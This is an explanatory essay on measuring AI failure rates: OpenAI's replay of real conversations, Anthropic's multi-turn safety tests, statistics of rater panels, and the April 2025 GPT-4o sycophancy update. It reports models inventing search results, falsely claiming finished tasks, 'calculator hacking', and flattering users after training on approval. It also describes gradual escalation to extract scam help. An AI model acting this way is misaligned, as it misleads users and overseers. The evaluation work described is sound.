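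Reweighting also leaves the prompts within each kind unchanged. Suppose testers' attacks succeed 30% of the time, while those of real users, who are less skilled, succeed 10% of the time. The weighted estimate of the attacks' contribution will be three times too high, even if the share of attacks is exactly right. Outsiders also rarely know what share of real prompts each kind makes up.

### Replaying real conversations

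Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took their prompts from real conversations instead. Their method, deployment simulation, uses an unreleased model to replay old conversations. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, for example, they started with ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-5.2 had been the assistant.

The researchers drew user messages uniformly at random from these conversations and cut each conversation off after the chosen message, which might be several turns in. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply in an environment meant to resemble the real product. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before. For each kind on the updated list, the researchers settled on instructions for a grader and used the share of replies it flagged as the forecast. After the release, they ran the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations to check the forecasts.

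The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It included only the versions that reason before answering. Graders built on GPT-5 tracked twenty categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or claiming to have finished a task.

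For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine of the content categories, and OpenAI reports results on it in its system cards. These prompts also come from real users, though OpenAI selected them differently, so they are a demanding comparison for a method based on real traffic.

### Whether failures become more or less common

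A company deciding whether to release a new model may mainly want to know whether it will misbehave more or less than the old one. In the nine shared categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts got it right in 7.

| Category and models | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Simulation, per 100,000 replies | Challenging Prompts, share unsafe |
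|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 26.1 to 14.3 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 to 17.8 | 37.9 to 27.6 | 15.9% to 2.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 to 88.7 | 56.2 to 37.8 | 6.6% to 3.9% |

The violent wrongdoing category covers help with violent harm or related crimes. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers in this category more than twice as often as GPT-5. In real use, however, GPT-5.1's rate was lower than GPT-5's by a factor of 1.8. The simulated rates were about a quarter too low for both models, but the ratio between them almost exactly matched the ratio in real use.

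The test result could still have been correct for the prompts it contained. If prompts like these make up one in a thousand messages, their contribution to the failure rate would have risen from 1.8 to 4.1 per 100,000, while the contribution of all other prompts fell from 33.4 to 15.6. A model can get worse on the hardest prompts and better overall, and a test of only hard prompts would show only the decline. The same reversal happened in this category with GPT-5.4.

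For hate, the share of unsafe answers fell by a factor of more than seven in the test, but only about two in real use. Perhaps developers learn most from failures they already know about, so models improve more on those prompts than on others. The simulation underestimated the drop, putting it at 27% when it was actually 53%.

The simulation was wrong in only one of the 13 cases, sexual content, and the test was wrong there too. Both indicated an improvement, but the real rate rose by two-thirds.

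The score of 12 to 7 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods disagreed in only five cases. The simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, all five would favour the same one about one time in 16, even assuming the cases were independent. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer on Challenging Prompts, so that test could not indicate any direction. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the other method in 7 of 10.

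The simulation's own forecasts for extremism were not very reliable either. The simulated rates were 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. In a sample of about 200,000 conversations, those rates differ by about one case.

In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and the test 9 times, hardly better than chance. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change a lot, so a company can't tell whether a new forecast is the kind that was right 12 times out of 13 or the kind that was right 8 times out of 14, although a large predicted change presumably makes the first more likely.

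### Forecasts of the rate itself

Deployment simulation also estimates each failure rate, which is harder to get right than the direction. Over 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In real GPT-5.4 conversations, the graders flagged invented facts 322 times per 100,000 replies and extremism fewer than 5 times. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

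Williams and colleagues registered this comparison in advance as their main hypothesis, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast $p$ by how probable it made the actual outcome of $K$ failures in $N$ replies:

$$
\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\right].
$$

The simulation had a lower (better) loss than the rate from the previous model, GPT-5.2, in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (one-sided p = 0.66). A few common categories dominate the average because the loss depends heavily on the number of failures. For invented facts, the simulation gave 127 per 100,000, much further from the real rate of 322 than GPT-5.2's 268. For false statements about tools, the simulation gave 198, close to the real rate of 207, while GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65.

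The simulation was closer to the truth than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is expected, since assuming no change works well when little changes. But on average the simulation did not improve on the rate the company already had, as a method that needs hundreds of thousands of new replies should.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast real rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts. Challenging Prompts gives the percentage of unsafe answers on hard prompts, so the researchers had to convert this into a forecast for real use. For each category, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the test results and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. This resembles Meng's suggestion of learning from past elections, but three points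 are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts on non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

The simulation did better in 6 of the 9 categories, with p = 0.047 on a sign-flip test. If the two methods were equally good, the difference in each category could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as strongly as the actual results.

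The researchers say that this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. Later they found an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates and another in the previous model's rate for invented facts, and correcting both made the simulation look worse.

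| Stage of the analysis | Against the previous model's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Improved forecasts, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Only the forecasts in the first row existed when OpenAI released the model, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were all retrospective.

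### The 21-fold error

The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. In 700,000 conversations, that is about 246 cases instead of the predicted 12, a difference too large to be due to chance. The simulation predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

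Such an error can have two causes. The replay may differ from the real product, or the old conversations may differ from the new ones. To separate them, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be its failure rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{\text{own}}$ its rate when it replays its own, and $r_{\text{real}}$ its rate in real use. Then

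$$
\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{old}}}=\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{own}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{old}}}.
$$

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the prompts are the same, so any difference must come from the environment. In the second, only the prompts differ. The two ratios can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main fault, since fixed, was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have not yet shown that the fix makes forecasts for a later ChatGPT model more accurate.

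The small error from the prompts is encouraging because it means that older conversations were a reasonable substitute for newer ones. This result comes from four similar models released within about seven months. A model with a new ability might attract kinds of requests that older conversations do not contain. Williams and colleagues note that oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it would not help in that case, for the same reason that reweighting fails for kinds of use that a test never covered.

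Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor. Its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

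At first, when a model had to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one simulated, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. This shows that the sessions looked real to a GPT-5.4 judge, but not that the simulation can forecast how often agents misbehave. The study made predictions for GPT-5.5 in this setting but gave no results from after its release.

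### Finding failures that nobody listed

Counting failures in known categories would miss a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared with GPT-5.1, so no test prompts for it existed. The researchers found that their automated audit of a simulated deployment would have revealed it before release. Random real conversations have a clear advantage over chosen prompts here, because they can include prompts that cause failures nobody has imagined.

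For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that any new kind of misbehaviour would occur in less than 0.00286% of replies. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 real conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the overall chance of a miss below 5%, they allowed each kind at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This holds if a kind is expected to appear at least 20 times, and 20 divided by 700,000 is 0.00286%.

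The audit found nothing new. The threshold is almost seven times what the rule of three would give for the same sample, because the rule of three assumes that a single case is enough for detection. The threshold is still optimistic, since the only evidence that the audit can detect new misbehaviour is one fairly common example. A failure just below the threshold would occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

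### What outsiders can do without the company's data

Only the developer has recent conversations with its model. Williams and colleagues tested whether others could use the same method by trying it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors received free access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and agreed to have their conversations published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each generated a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

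Forecasts from WildChat differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. If a forecast of 10 per 100,000 were off by the average factor, the real rate would be about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 17.5 with OpenAI's data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would do better, which is more often than chance but hardly enough for a regulator to base a decision on.

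In the categories that concern dishonesty, the graders read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see because companies do not publish it. Without it, the average error with WildChat in these categories was 3.1 instead of 2.5, though the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are better than one might expect, given that the conversations were two or three years old and came from people who used much weaker models and had volunteered to share their chats. The results may not hold for other companies, because WildChat came from ChatGPT users and the researchers checked it only against ChatGPT.

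### Traffic missing from both the forecast and the check

The study covers one developer, OpenAI, which wrote the graders, ran the simulation and measured the outcome. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, which some people presumably choose for their more sensitive questions, and all traffic from companies and outside developers.

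The check after release can't show how much these omissions matter, because the researchers compared a forecast from filtered conversations with real results from conversations filtered in the same way. If failures were ten times as common in temporary chats, both numbers would be too low for ChatGPT as a whole but could still agree perfectly. The check tests whether one selected sample predicts another, so the correlation between selection and failure in Meng's identity remains unknown. Similarly, if the graders overlook half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

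One advantage of replaying old conversations is that the model seldom recognises them as a test. But the method grades only one reply at a time. The new model continues a conversation that an older model shaped, so the test doesn't show how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the length of the conversation appears to matter a great deal for some kinds of failure.

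### Single messages and whole conversations

Anthropic has tested how Claude responds to people who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, using single messages, longer simulated conversations and real conversations. The single messages were synthetic, and Anthropic tested them without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the product. Each model's score is the share of cases in which it responded appropriately.

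| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real older conversations, continued partway through | 36% | 73% | 91% |

All three models look almost equally safe on single messages, with Sonnet 4.5 marginally ahead of Opus 4.5. But on real conversations, Sonnet 4.5 fails three times as often as Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.1 fails seven times as often as Opus 4.5. The single-message results alone would have given no reason to prefer Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 and only a slight reason to replace Opus 4.1.

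The table shows that the choice of prompts can change both the size of the gap between models and their order. The three tests differ in more than length, so the table can't show which difference mattered most. The real conversations were a stress test, so the last row does not mean that Opus 4.1 responded badly to 64% of users in distress.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The company argues against relying on single prompts because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. Business Standard describes an example in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, but the whole conversation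 reveals a plan to target vulnerable people.

Anthropic therefore recommends that a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails a conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate, so the score is a rate per conversation. If 2% of replies were inappropriate, independently of one another, the model would fail 18% of conversations with ten replies. Evaluators can't compare this rate directly with rates per reply like those in the deployment simulation study.

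Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic found test results can also shift with details such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. The company warns that a model could score well on a test of refusals by declining every question about suicide, which would leave a person in crisis without help. It recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

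Tests with a simulated user can show that five messages of gentle persuasion are enough to make a model help with a scam. But somebody has to choose the simulated user's goal and persistence, and those choices select prompts just as a human tester's do. A company has to look at real conversations to find out how many real users would send those five messages.

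## How many raters, and which people

Even with a perfect sample of prompts, somebody still has to decide which answers are failures. Often only a few people do this, and some are much stricter than others. If evaluators want to know how users or the public would judge a model, the raters are a sample of those people, and five raters are a small sample no matter how many answers each one reads.

### Strict and lenient raters

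Suppose $R$ raters all judge the same $N$ answers and score each one 1 if they find it unsafe and 0 if they find it safe. The score that rater $j$ gives answer $i$ is

$$
Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}.
$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score we would get if everyone in the population judged every possible answer. The term $a_i$ describes how much more often than average people call answer $i$ unsafe, and $b_j$ describes how much stricter than average rater $j$ is. Everything else goes into $e_{ij}$, such as one rater's sensitivity to a particular topic or a moment of inattention. If the answers and the raters are independent random samples, the variance of the average score is

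$$
\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NR}.
$$

$N$ does not appear in the middle term, so collecting more answers never reduces the error that comes from having few raters.

Take an item variance of 0.04, a rater variance of 0.02 and a residual variance of 0.15. They add up to 0.21, which is the variance of a single yes-or-no score when 30% of all scores are "unsafe". A rater variance of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so it would be quite normal for one rater to call 16% of the answers unsafe and another 44%. With five raters and 1,000 answers, the variance is

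$$
\frac{0.04}{1{,}000}+\frac{0.02}{5}+\frac{0.15}{5{,}000} = 0.00004+0.004+0.00003 = 0.00407,
$$

and the 95% margin of error is about 12.5 percentage points. The middle term accounts for 98% of the variance.

| Raters | Answers | Total ratings | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | ±13.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | ±12.5 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | ±12.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | ±6.3 |
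| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | ±3.0 |
| 100 | 5,000 (each rater judges a different 50) | 5,000 | ±3.0 |

The last two rows have almost the same margin, although one design needs twenty times as many ratings as the other. The number of different raters matters most, and the raters don't all have to judge the same answers. When each rater judges different answers, the formula becomes the design effect for conversations from the same tester, with raters in place of testers and a correlation of $0.02/0.21$, or about 0.1.

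These margins apply only if evaluators already know the three variances. If they estimate the rater variance from the same five people, the multiplier of 1.96 rises to about 2.8, and the margin for five raters and 1,000 answers grows to nearly 18 points.

The choice of raters affects comparisons between models less if the same people judge both, because a strict rater is strict with both and $b_j$ cancels out of the difference. Raters may still disagree about which model is better, and that disagreement does not cancel. In OpenAI's exercise on planning violent attacks, the published margin of error around GPT-5's win rate was about 1.4 points. If that rate varied among the 25 raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of raters alone would contribute a margin of 3.9 points.

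### Many answers with one rating each

Korn and Welty (2026) point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers use one to five raters per item. With 5,000 ratings, a study could collect one rating on each of 5,000 answers or a hundred on each of 50, and researchers disagree about which is better.

The older argument for one rating per item comes from work on training data. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, simulated workers who label examples for a learning algorithm and sometimes make mistakes. When workers were right 75% of the time, decision trees did better with several labels per example on budgets up to about 60,000 labels, and better with one label on each of many more examples above that. When workers were right only 55% of the time, one label per example was better from a budget of about 4,000 labels. Given enough examples, the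 algorithm learns the general pattern despite the mistakes.

Lin and colleagues wrote that test sets clearly need several labels per item. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that this is often wrong for tests meant to identify the better of two binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes such as safe and unsafe. With a large enough labeling budget, a single label per item gives the best chance of choosing correctly. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, including small budgets, and one label per item was consistently best.

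If each label is right with probability $q$, the majority of three is right with probability $3q^2-2q^3$, which is 89.6% for $q=0.8$. The expected gap between the two classifiers' test scores is the true gap multiplied by $2q-1$. Taking a majority of three raises this factor from 0.6 to 0.792, which makes the expected gap 1.32 times as large. Spending the same money on three times as many items, with one label each, is better because it reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt3$, or 1.73.

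The proof assumes that every item has a correct label, the one most people in the rater population would choose. It also assumes that evaluators draw new raters at random for every item, so no single rater's strictness affects the whole test. Under that second assumption, the variance formula agrees with Dorner and Hardt. If 5,000 different people provide the 5,000 ratings in the example above, the margin is 1.3 points with one rating on each of 5,000 answers and 1.7 points with five ratings on each of 1,000 answers.

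### Many ratings for each answer

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for tests in which the correct answer is a range of human opinion. They used seven real datasets, mostly of social media posts that people had rated for offensiveness or hate speech. Most of the datasets had only three to six ratings per item, too few to test directly what a hundred would add, so the researchers simulated additional ratings.

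For each dataset, the researchers fitted one distribution to the items' average ratings and another to the spread of each item's ratings. The simulator draws an average and a spread for each new item, then draws as many ratings as the researchers want. It also simulates answers from two models. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, so it is as good as a model can be. For model B, the simulator shifts each item's average by a small random amount. Since A is better by construction, a good test should find a statistically significant difference between them. The researchers repeated this, typically 10,000 times for each combination of number of items and number of ratings, and recorded the average p-value.

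Five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common measures. With 1,000 items, reaching significance on mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean answer and the mean human rating, took at least 25 ratings per item. When the shifts were at most 0.1, the smallest sufficient total for this measure ranged from 2,000 ratings for toxic comments to 100,000 for tweets about Brexit. The real Brexit dataset has 6,720 ratings, six for each of 1,120 tweets. In six of the seven datasets, the best way to divide the smallest sufficient total was 100 ratings per item, which meant rating only 20 of the toxic comments.

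To see why so many ratings help, suppose that ratings run from 0 to 1, and that people's ratings of an item and the model's answers to it both have a standard deviation of 0.3. With five ratings and five answers per item, the two averages will usually differ by more than 0.1 through chance alone, so even a perfect model appears to make errors. If a worse model's true average is off by 0.05, its expected error is only 0.005 higher, because the shift often moves its average closer to the human one. With 100 of each, the same shift raises the expected error by 0.021. The extra ratings and answers reduce the noise and also make the measured difference between the models about four times as large.

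Another measure counts only how many items each model wins by coming closer to the human average. Homan and colleagues conclude that this measure benefits more from extra items, because small changes in an item's score seldom change which model wins. Their tables support this less clearly. The smallest sufficient budget used 100 ratings per item in six of the seven datasets with shifts of up to 0.1, but between one and 50 with shifts twice as large.

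In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to ratings in categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item. For every dataset, at least one measure gave reliable results with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten per item. This is far fewer than tens of thousands, but it applies to the most favourable measure for each dataset, so a team that has already chosen its measure may need far more.

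The choice of measure also explains most of the conflict with Dorner and Hardt. Suppose 51 of 100 people find one answer toxic and 95 of 100 find another toxic. When testing whether a model agrees with the majority, both answers simply count as toxic, and a handful of ratings will usually show the correct majority view of the second. A handful is poor at distinguishing 51% from 95%, though, which is necessary when testing whether the model predicts how divided people are. Korn and Welty therefore recommend more items for measuring agreement with the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

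### Keeping track of who gave each rating

The simulations by Homan and colleagues leave out the rater term. They draw the ratings for each item independently, as if no rater judged more than one item, so strict and lenient raters average out over the whole test. In practice, the same people usually judge many items, so a small panel would add error that the case for 100 ratings per item did not include.

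Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, included that error. They simulated tests by resampling datasets that record which rater gave each rating. One method drew a new group of raters for each item, as the earlier studies had in effect done. The other drew the raters once and kept them for all items, like a real panel. Model B was now a copy of model A with a fixed share of its answers changed at random.

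One of the datasets was DICES, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Accuracy here means agreement with the most common human answer. When the researchers changed 30% of model B's answers and used 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 with new raters for each conversation and 0.045 with a fixed panel, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. When they changed 20% of the answers, 25,000 ratings were enough to get below that threshold with new raters, but 50,000, the most they tried, were not enough with a fixed panel. An evaluator who ignored the raters' identities could report a significant difference between two models that another panel would often fail to confirm.

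The second dataset contained social media comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same people rating a whole batch. When the simulation kept each batch's raters together, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, but the best number of ratings per comment was still one. That fits the older advice, because the data came from more than 17,000 raters and new batches added new people as well as new comments. For mean absolute error, the best number rose from 9 to 20, and for DICES it rose from 40 to 100.

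Resampling 123 raters can show how results would vary with different combinations of them, but it cannot add an opinion that none of them held. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that resampling a finite pool is a poor substitute for recruiting more people.

### DICES and PRISM

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how safety judgements differ between groups of people, which the usual three to five ratings per conversation cannot show. The conversations came from people told to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For one set of 350 conversations, the team aimed for equal numbers of American raters in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater judged all 350 on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches.

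The team removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This is sensible, but it can remove real differences between people. Someone who calls all 350 conversations safe may not have read them, or may be very lenient. Excluding such people makes the remaining raters more alike than the population is.

The 104 who remained included 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. Even with 104 ratings per conversation, a comparison between two of these groups depends on fewer than 50 people. If the rater variance within each group is 0.02, as in the earlier example, the difference in average strictness between two groups of 25 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Asking both groups to judge another thousand conversations would barely reduce that margin.

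Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. Latine raters agreed most when measured by inter-rater reliability, which usually discounts agreement expected by chance, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. The two measures can conflict because people who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time, even if they hardly distinguish one conversation from another. A reader could not tell from a single agreement figure in a system card whether the raters had drawn the same distinctions or had called nearly everything safe.

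*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a larger and more varied pool of 1,500 people. They filled in a survey about their background and preferences, then rated language models without guidelines on what makes an answer good. The project recruited one sample to match United Kingdom census figures and another to match United States figures, and it linked every rating to the rater's profile. It also deliberately included controversial and value-laden topics, on which people from different cultures often disagree.

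DICES has similar numbers of raters in each group, which makes comparisons between groups more precise, but its overall average does not estimate the average for Americans in general. Almost half of the remaining raters, for example, belonged to Generation Z. A sample that matches the census gives a better estimate of the overall average but may contain very few people from a small minority.

### Reweighting the raters

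If evaluators know the population's make-up, they can correct an unbalanced pool of raters by weighting each group's average rating by that group's share of the population. Survey researchers call this post-stratification, and the same method can correct an unbalanced mix of prompts.

Imagine a pool of 100 raters in which half are under 30, while only 20% of the population is.

| Group | Raters | Share of population | Answers rated unsafe |
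|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 30 and over | 50 | 80% | 40% |

The plain average is 30%, and the post-stratified estimate is $0.2\times20\%+0.8\times40\%=36\%$. If the company had decided to delay any model when people rate more than a third of its answers unsafe, the same model, with the same answers, would pass using the plain average and fail using the post-stratified estimate.

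The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 50 older raters. If the variance between raters is the same within both groups and there are plenty of answers, the 100 raters give about as precise an estimate as 74 recruited in the right proportions.

The method becomes unstable when evaluators divide the pool by several characteristics at once. The twelve groups in DICES contain fewer than eight people each on average, and dividing them again by gender would leave about four. A multilevel model deals with this by combining each group's own average $\bar y_g$ with the overall average $\bar y$:

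$$
\hat\theta_g = w_g\,\bar y_g+(1-w_g)\,\bar y, \qquad w_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_g}.
$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between groups, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between raters within a group, and $n_g$ is the number of raters in the group. Suppose both variances are 0.01 and the overall average is 30%. If a group has only two raters and they call 60% of the answers unsafe, the group's average gets a weight of two-thirds and its estimate is 50%. With 50 raters the weight would be 0.98, and the estimate would be very close to the group's average. Evaluators can then apply the population shares to these steadier estimates. But the method relies on the assumption that a group with few raters probably resembles the others. If its members judge answers differently, their estimate will tend to be too close to everyone else's opinion.

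Neither method helps if the raters in a group rate differently from how its other members would. Suppose people over 30 who take online rating jobs have seen a lot of unpleasant content and call 40% of the answers unsafe, while others over 30 would call 50% unsafe. The true figure for the population would be close to 44%, but the post-stratified estimate would remain 36%, even with 10,000 raters. Matching the census has the same weakness. PRISM's raters were all English-speaking crowdworkers, so no weighting of their answers can show what people who speak only Khmer would think. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographic categories as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, so two people in the same category may have little in common that matters for a rating.

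Evaluators who weight ratings to match the population also assume that everyone's opinion should count equally. If an answer contains a slur against a group that makes up 2% of the population, that group's ratings make up only 2% of a perfectly weighted average. Evaluators might instead want the opinion of the people the answer insults, or of the model's users, who may be younger than the general population. They have to decide this before recruiting, because a pool that represents the public may contain almost nobody from the group they need.

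### Error or difference of opinion

Many evaluators treat disagreement between raters as error. They assume that each answer is either safe or unsafe, that raters sometimes get it wrong, and that a majority vote removes most of the mistakes. Others treat disagreement as a real difference between people that the results should show. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, takes the second approach. Its target is the distribution of human labels, and it distinguishes this aim from recovering a hidden true label.

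When a majority vote decides whether an answer is unsafe, the number of raters can greatly change the reported failure rate. Suppose that 40% of people would call each of a model's answers unsafe. On average, 40% of individual ratings will be "unsafe", however many people rate each answer. But if evaluators draw new raters for every answer, the share of answers that a majority calls unsafe should be about 40% with one rater per answer, 32% with five, and 2% with 101. If the whole population voted, it would be zero. Two companies could therefore report very different failure rates for identical models because one used more raters per answer.

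Evaluators often cannot tell from their data whether raters were careless or sincerely disagreed about particular answers. When each person rates each answer once, the residual term in the variance formula combines the two. Asking the same people again later would help separate them. If 40% object each time and they are mostly the same people, they probably mean it. If a different 40% object each time, the ratings contain a lot of noise, and averaging is the right treatment. Checking whether objections cluster by topic or by group also helps.

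The right treatment also depends on the question. Two pharmacists would be a better panel than 2,000 members of the public for judging whether a chatbot gave a dangerous dose of a painkiller for a child, because that is a factual question. Whether a joke is offensive, however, depends only on how people take it. Safety ratings tend to mix the two kinds of question. The DICES form asks about misinformation, which raters can get wrong, about unfair bias, on which they may reasonably differ, and about policy breaches, which are defined by the company's own rules. A majority vote may be a reasonable summary of the misinformation ratings, but for unfair bias, the share of people who object and who they are would be more informative.

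### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of these methods assume that evaluators asked raters the right question. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

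OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while the company compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

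None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. It had to choose between positive results from users and the vague unease of a few experts. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

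Unlike most tests, the A/B test used ratings from actual users having their own conversations, so OpenAI did not have to guess how crowdworkers' opinions would carry over to customers. But thumbs-up ratings are a poor measure of sycophancy and may rise as a model gets better at flattery, because a sycophantic answer wins approval at the expense of something else, such as honesty or the user's longer-term interests.

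More users would not have helped. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for that share runs from 50% to 69%, and with 10,000 it runs from 59% to 61%. The bigger trial would make the company more certain that people prefer flattery, but it would not show whether flattery is good for them. A more representative sample or reweighted results would have the same problem, because the ratings measure only what people prefer.

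The update also trained the model on approval, through a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test was not an independent check, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do better on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

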